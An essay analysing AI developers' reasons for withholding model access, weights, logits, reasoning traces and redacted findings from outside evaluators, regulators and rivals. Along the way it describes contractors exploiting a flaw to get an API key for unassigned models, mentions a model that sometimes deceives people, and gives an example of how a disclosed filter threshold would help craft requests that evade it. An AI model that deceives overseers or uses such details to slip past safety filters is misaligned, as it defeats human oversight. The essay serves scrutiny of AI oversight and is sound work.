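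A second failure on the same platforms shows that contractors pose a real risk. Several contractors exploited a flaw to get an API key, which lets a program use a company's models directly. They used it for models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which they could reach for about two weeks. This may be the breach that Bloomberg reported in April. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody took any weights. In his commentary on the Risk Report, thezvi wrote that by far his main worry about the key would be distillation, which means training another model on a model's outputs. Developers are therefore right that outsiders with accounts could help someone copy a model, but they accept that risk when the outsiders are useful to them.

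OpenAI's terms for its contractors help show what a developer considers safe. Its *Professional services security measures* (2026) apply to companies that provide services to OpenAI or on its behalf, and whose staff may have access to its systems and models. A contractor must name everyone involved at least 15 days before the work starts, verify their identities and check for criminal records. It must keep security logs for at least a year, report a security incident within 24 hours and let OpenAI inspect its compliance.

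The terms also bar people on a project from doing similar work for another AI lab at the same time without OpenAI's written consent. This makes the same restriction on evaluators look sincere, because OpenAI also imposes it on people who have nothing to do with safety oversight. But the restriction covers only the individuals on the project, so the contractor can send other people to a rival. If OpenAI barred an evaluator's whole organisation from working with rivals, it would be treating the evaluator more strictly than its own contractors.

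Some contractor terms would be wrong for evaluators. One prohibits contractors from telling a regulator about a security incident involving OpenAI unless OpenAI directs them to or the law requires it. An evaluator bound by that term could find a serious breach and need OpenAI's permission to report it.

Developers also run models in data centres owned by cloud companies, some of which build competing models. This shows that a developer can trust a rival with its weights under the right contract. The arrangement is weak evidence that a small nonprofit could hold the same weights safely, because a large cloud company has far more to spend on security and far more to lose from a theft.

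### When the tester is a rival

OpenAI and Anthropic have let each other test their models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI* (Crouse, 2025) reported that OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested several OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Both companies published their results. According to iAfrica, each gave the other special access to versions with fewer safeguards. Shortly after the tests, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access and accused it of breaking the terms of service by using Claude data for competitive purposes.

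In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic came close to a more formal arrangement, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. A Chinese summary of that story, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, gives the terms. The agreement would have been legally binding. Each company would have tested the other's commercial models, but not its unreleased ones, for weaknesses and dangers through the ordinary API. Both promised not to keep the other's data from the tests.

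OpenAI and Anthropic dropped a deal to test each other's AI after lawyers had started on the contracts, and nobody has publicly explained why. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026), an article for investors, suggests some reasons. A tester with access to a rival's model could distil it, and would learn where its abilities and safeguards fail. A written warning from a rival could also be used against the developer in court if it released the model anyway. Elon Musk, who has proposed a similar scheme, said "the liability in that case would be enormous".

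The reported terms would have kept the first two risks small, because the models were already on sale and neither company was supposed to keep the other's data. Liability is different because it arises only if the tester finds something wrong. A developer that refuses access for this reason is avoiding bad news, even if its lawyers sincerely regard the refusal as ordinary caution. Ehsan points out that the first company to accept testing creates a record that its competitors avoid, so a rule that applied to every company would remove that disadvantage.

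Cooperation between rivals also carries an antitrust risk. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI development. The complaint relies on the companies' public statements, and the suit came too late to explain why the testing talks failed, but it gives lawyers another reason to be cautious about deals between rivals. Using an independent evaluator would avoid most of this risk.

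The talks weaken the objection to letting outside evaluators question commercial models, though they don't prove any objection false. If a developer would consider giving its closest competitor that access, it has little reason to refuse it to an evaluator that doesn't build models. But the talks excluded unreleased models, which suggests that both companies really do regard early access as valuable to a rival.

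### A method or an embarrassment?

Someone who has read the full text of a redacted passage can try to rewrite it so that it reports the finding without revealing the technique. If that works, the developer didn't need to cut the whole passage. A second check is whether the developer publishes the same kind of detail when it is flattering. A company that reports how much computing power went into a successful test, but treats the figure as a secret when the test goes badly, is probably not worried about rivals.

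Anthropic's Risk Report contains a case of the first kind. Before publishing it, the company gave its model Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to check the draft for omissions and excessive redactions. In the review, which Anthropic published, the model objected that the company had completely redacted one of the most informative incidents about whether its models behave as intended. It said Anthropic could have described the incident in abstract terms, and that "the public record is poorer for its absence".

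Anthropic's own model is not an independent reviewer, and its review mentioned the conflict of interest. Anthropic may also have had a good reason for the redaction that it couldn't state, such as a promise to another organisation. But the model had access to the full text when it objected, and Anthropic called the review's criticisms fair, so an outside evaluator should look at the redaction.

The rest of the Risk Report is evidence against the idea that Anthropic uses secrecy mainly to avoid embarrassment. Anthropic disclosed the missing filters and raised its estimate of the risk from its models, which was very low in February, to low. thezvi welcomed this, but only on the assumption that the published failures are typical of the ones the company kept back. Outsiders can't check that assumption, and a developer that wanted to look candid would also admit some failures while hiding the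 worst.

Questions from Congress can be sorted in the same way. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office listed questions that Anthropic had not fully answered about three security incidents, which the company had found by reviewing 141,006 test runs. Casar asked which models, dates and kinds of test the review covered, and whether anyone had warned the company. A rival probably could not use the answers. Casar also asked for the prompts Anthropic had given the models, which might expose test material. His question about what the models' reasoning traces showed could be answered in a paragraph, without releasing the traces.

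### Four requests

A developer has a genuine objection to handing over a copy of its model's weights, even if cloud companies already hold them, because every extra copy adds to the risk of theft. A developer that refuses to send the weights but lets the evaluator run calculations on the developer's servers is protecting the weights. If it refuses that access too, it needs another reason, because the risk of theft doesn't explain much of the refusal.

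Whether an objection to sharing logits is reasonable depends on how many the evaluator wants. For a transcript of 5,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, the full set contains 500 million numbers, but only 5,000 of these are needed to give the log-probabilities of the tokens in the transcript. Those 5,000 log-probabilities are usually enough to measure rare behaviour, so refusing to share them would look like an excuse. A developer can reasonably refuse to share the full set, because that is the set that helps someone copy the model.

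Objections to sharing raw reasoning traces are harder to judge, because the traces are useful to anyone trying to copy the model. But a developer that has already shown them to outside evaluators, as OpenAI has, can't easily claim that merely reading them is too dangerous. It can still insist that evaluators read them on its premises and take no copies. If it refuses access even on those terms, I would treat that as a warning sign, particularly if it has just reported that the model sometimes deceives people.

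The contractor comparison gives the least support to letting embedded staff publish freely, because no developer lets its contractors publish whatever they learn. But contractors aren't hired to inform the public, so it is more useful to ask whether a narrower rule could protect the secret. Anthropic's terms for METR suggest that one can, at least on paper, since they limit redactions to categories fixed in advance. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), the companies justified their earlier demands for control over evaluators' publications by the need to protect trade secrets. A right to remove secrets would meet that need without a right to approve the whole report, which would also cover criticism that contains no secret.

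Embedded staff could still reveal a method by accident, since they may not know which details a rival lacks. The developer therefore has a good reason to read drafts before publication.

### Do access rules help incumbents or restrain them?

Critics of refusals argue that secrecy lets the leading companies avoid scrutiny that would drive away customers or prompt regulation. These companies have the most to lose from a bad report, and can describe almost any internal fact as commercially sensitive. The chemical industry's record gives this argument some support, because reviewers rejected a good many of the secrecy claims they checked, at least in part. But they upheld most of the claims, and the leading AI developers have reported more of their own failures than the law required.

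Critics of mandated access see a different danger, regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain. Ehsan argues that compulsory cross-testing would raise the fixed cost of releasing a frontier model, which large companies can absorb more easily. If supporting outside evaluators cost a developer $5 million a year, that would be 0.05% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue and 10% for one with $50 million. Four weeks of testing before a release would also be an inconvenience for a company with many products, but could be a serious problem for one with a single model and a few months of funding.

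Small developers may also have more to lose from leaks. If a start-up's main asset is one unusual training method, a leak could end the company, whereas a market leader would lose one advantage among many. The evaluator would also probably do most of its other work for the start-up's largest competitors. Officials should take this objection seriously when it comes from a company with no market position to defend.

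A revenue threshold deals with much of this problem. California applies its strictest requirements only to developers with revenue above $500 million, for whom the hypothetical $5 million would be at most 1% of revenue. But a small company can also build a dangerous model, especially as the cost of a given ability falls. A law could instead tie the duty to what the model can do and have a public fund pay for testing smaller developers' models.

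When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can examine its activations and gradients, so a duty to give evaluators white-box access adds very little burden after release. The burden comes before release, through delay and paperwork. Testing before release also matters more for these models, because the developer can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. Developers of open models have fewer secrets to protect, but they may have a stronger objection to the delay and paperwork.

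Leading companies have themselves asked for some of the rules. In *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, Axios predicted that Amodei's proposal for compulsory testing would bring new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. Amodei answers that powerful models resemble cars, aircraft and drugs, which must pass tests before the public can use them. Anthropic could benefit from such a law and still be right that the tests are necessary.

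A company's position on mandated access is weak evidence of its motives. Critics can accuse a leading developer of protecting itself whether it resists access or supports a law requiring it. The terms a company seeks are better evidence. One that wants mandatory testing but also wants to choose its evaluators, approve their reports and set the security standards would gain a barrier against smaller rivals without accepting much scrutiny. A company that accepts evaluators it didn't choose gives up some of that control.

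The same question arises for the industry's plans to regulate itself. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026), the three companies intend to set up a safety standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027. They know more about frontier models than anyone else and could agree on standards faster than a legislature could. But a body run by three incumbents could declare their existing confidentiality terms good practice, and every smaller developer and evaluator would then have to argue against an industry standard. Ehsan warns that leading companies that certify each other may raise barriers to entry without making anyone much safer. Outside members with voting power would reduce that risk.

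### Rules that only some companies have read

Governments can also favour incumbents by keeping the rules secret. The White House finished its voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models at the start of August 2026. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies at a White House meeting about the framework that week, and that smaller AI labs were unhappy. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) confirmed in September that the government had still not published the framework.

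According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, more than 25 organisations from the left and right wrote to the White House asking for the framework to be published. They argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest labs while everyone else has to guess. Officials had shown the framework to a selected group of companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. Companies that have read it can prepare the right tests and documents before they finish a model, while others may not know whether it covers their models.

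It is too early to measure the damage. The scheme is voluntary and only a few months old, and many smaller developers' models may fall outside it. But the advantage of having read the framework is easy to understand, and publishing the framework would remove that advantage with little downside.

The Protect Democracy Project sued over the framework that Allen (2026) described in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. On 30 October, the government told the group that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. One of them is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

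The government cited Exemptions 1, 3 and 5 of the Freedom of Information Act for the framework itself. These protect classified information, material that another statute keeps secret, and privileged internal discussions. The government did not cite Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets, so protecting developers' secrets is not its stated reason for withholding the framework from the public.

Part of the framework may well deserve protection, because details of a test for cyberattack skills could help an attacker. In *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) accepts this but sees no reason to hide basic definitions, such as which models the framework covers, or the criteria for judging those models. He adds that secrecy invites suspicion of cronyism whether the government clears a model or blocks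 it. He also asks whether a developer that made a false safety claim could still be liable for damage after the government approved its model. If approval did protect the company, the firms with the best access to the framework would get that protection first.

The test about existing sharing also applies to the government, which has already shown the framework to the companies whose models it will review. It therefore can't be keeping the contents secret to stop those companies from preparing for the tests. It could be keeping them from foreign governments, but that would not explain why it hasn't shown the framework to smaller American developers.

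### When the motives are mixed

Many refusals have more than one motive. A developer's security team may worry about theft, its lawyers about liability and its executives about headlines, and all of them can support the same refusal. People also tend to find a risk more convincing when it gives them an excuse to avoid something unpleasant, so someone who exaggerates a risk may believe the claim.

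A developer's motives don't determine whether its secret is real. A rival could profit from a valuable training method even if the developer also has other reasons to keep it private, and a sincere developer can claim protection for something every competitor already knows. An official would need internal emails and a great deal of time to establish a company's motives, but can often check the harm from disclosure by asking a competent engineer what a rival would do with the information.

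A passage can also contain both a secret and an embarrassing result. Suppose an evaluator writes that a filter blocks only requests it scores as at least 90% likely to be dangerous, and therefore missed a third of the dangerous requests in a test. The 90% threshold would help someone design requests that get through, while the failure rate shows the public how well the filter works. The developer can keep the threshold confidential while it fixes the filter, but it shouldn't be able to use the threshold as a reason to remove the failure rate from the report.
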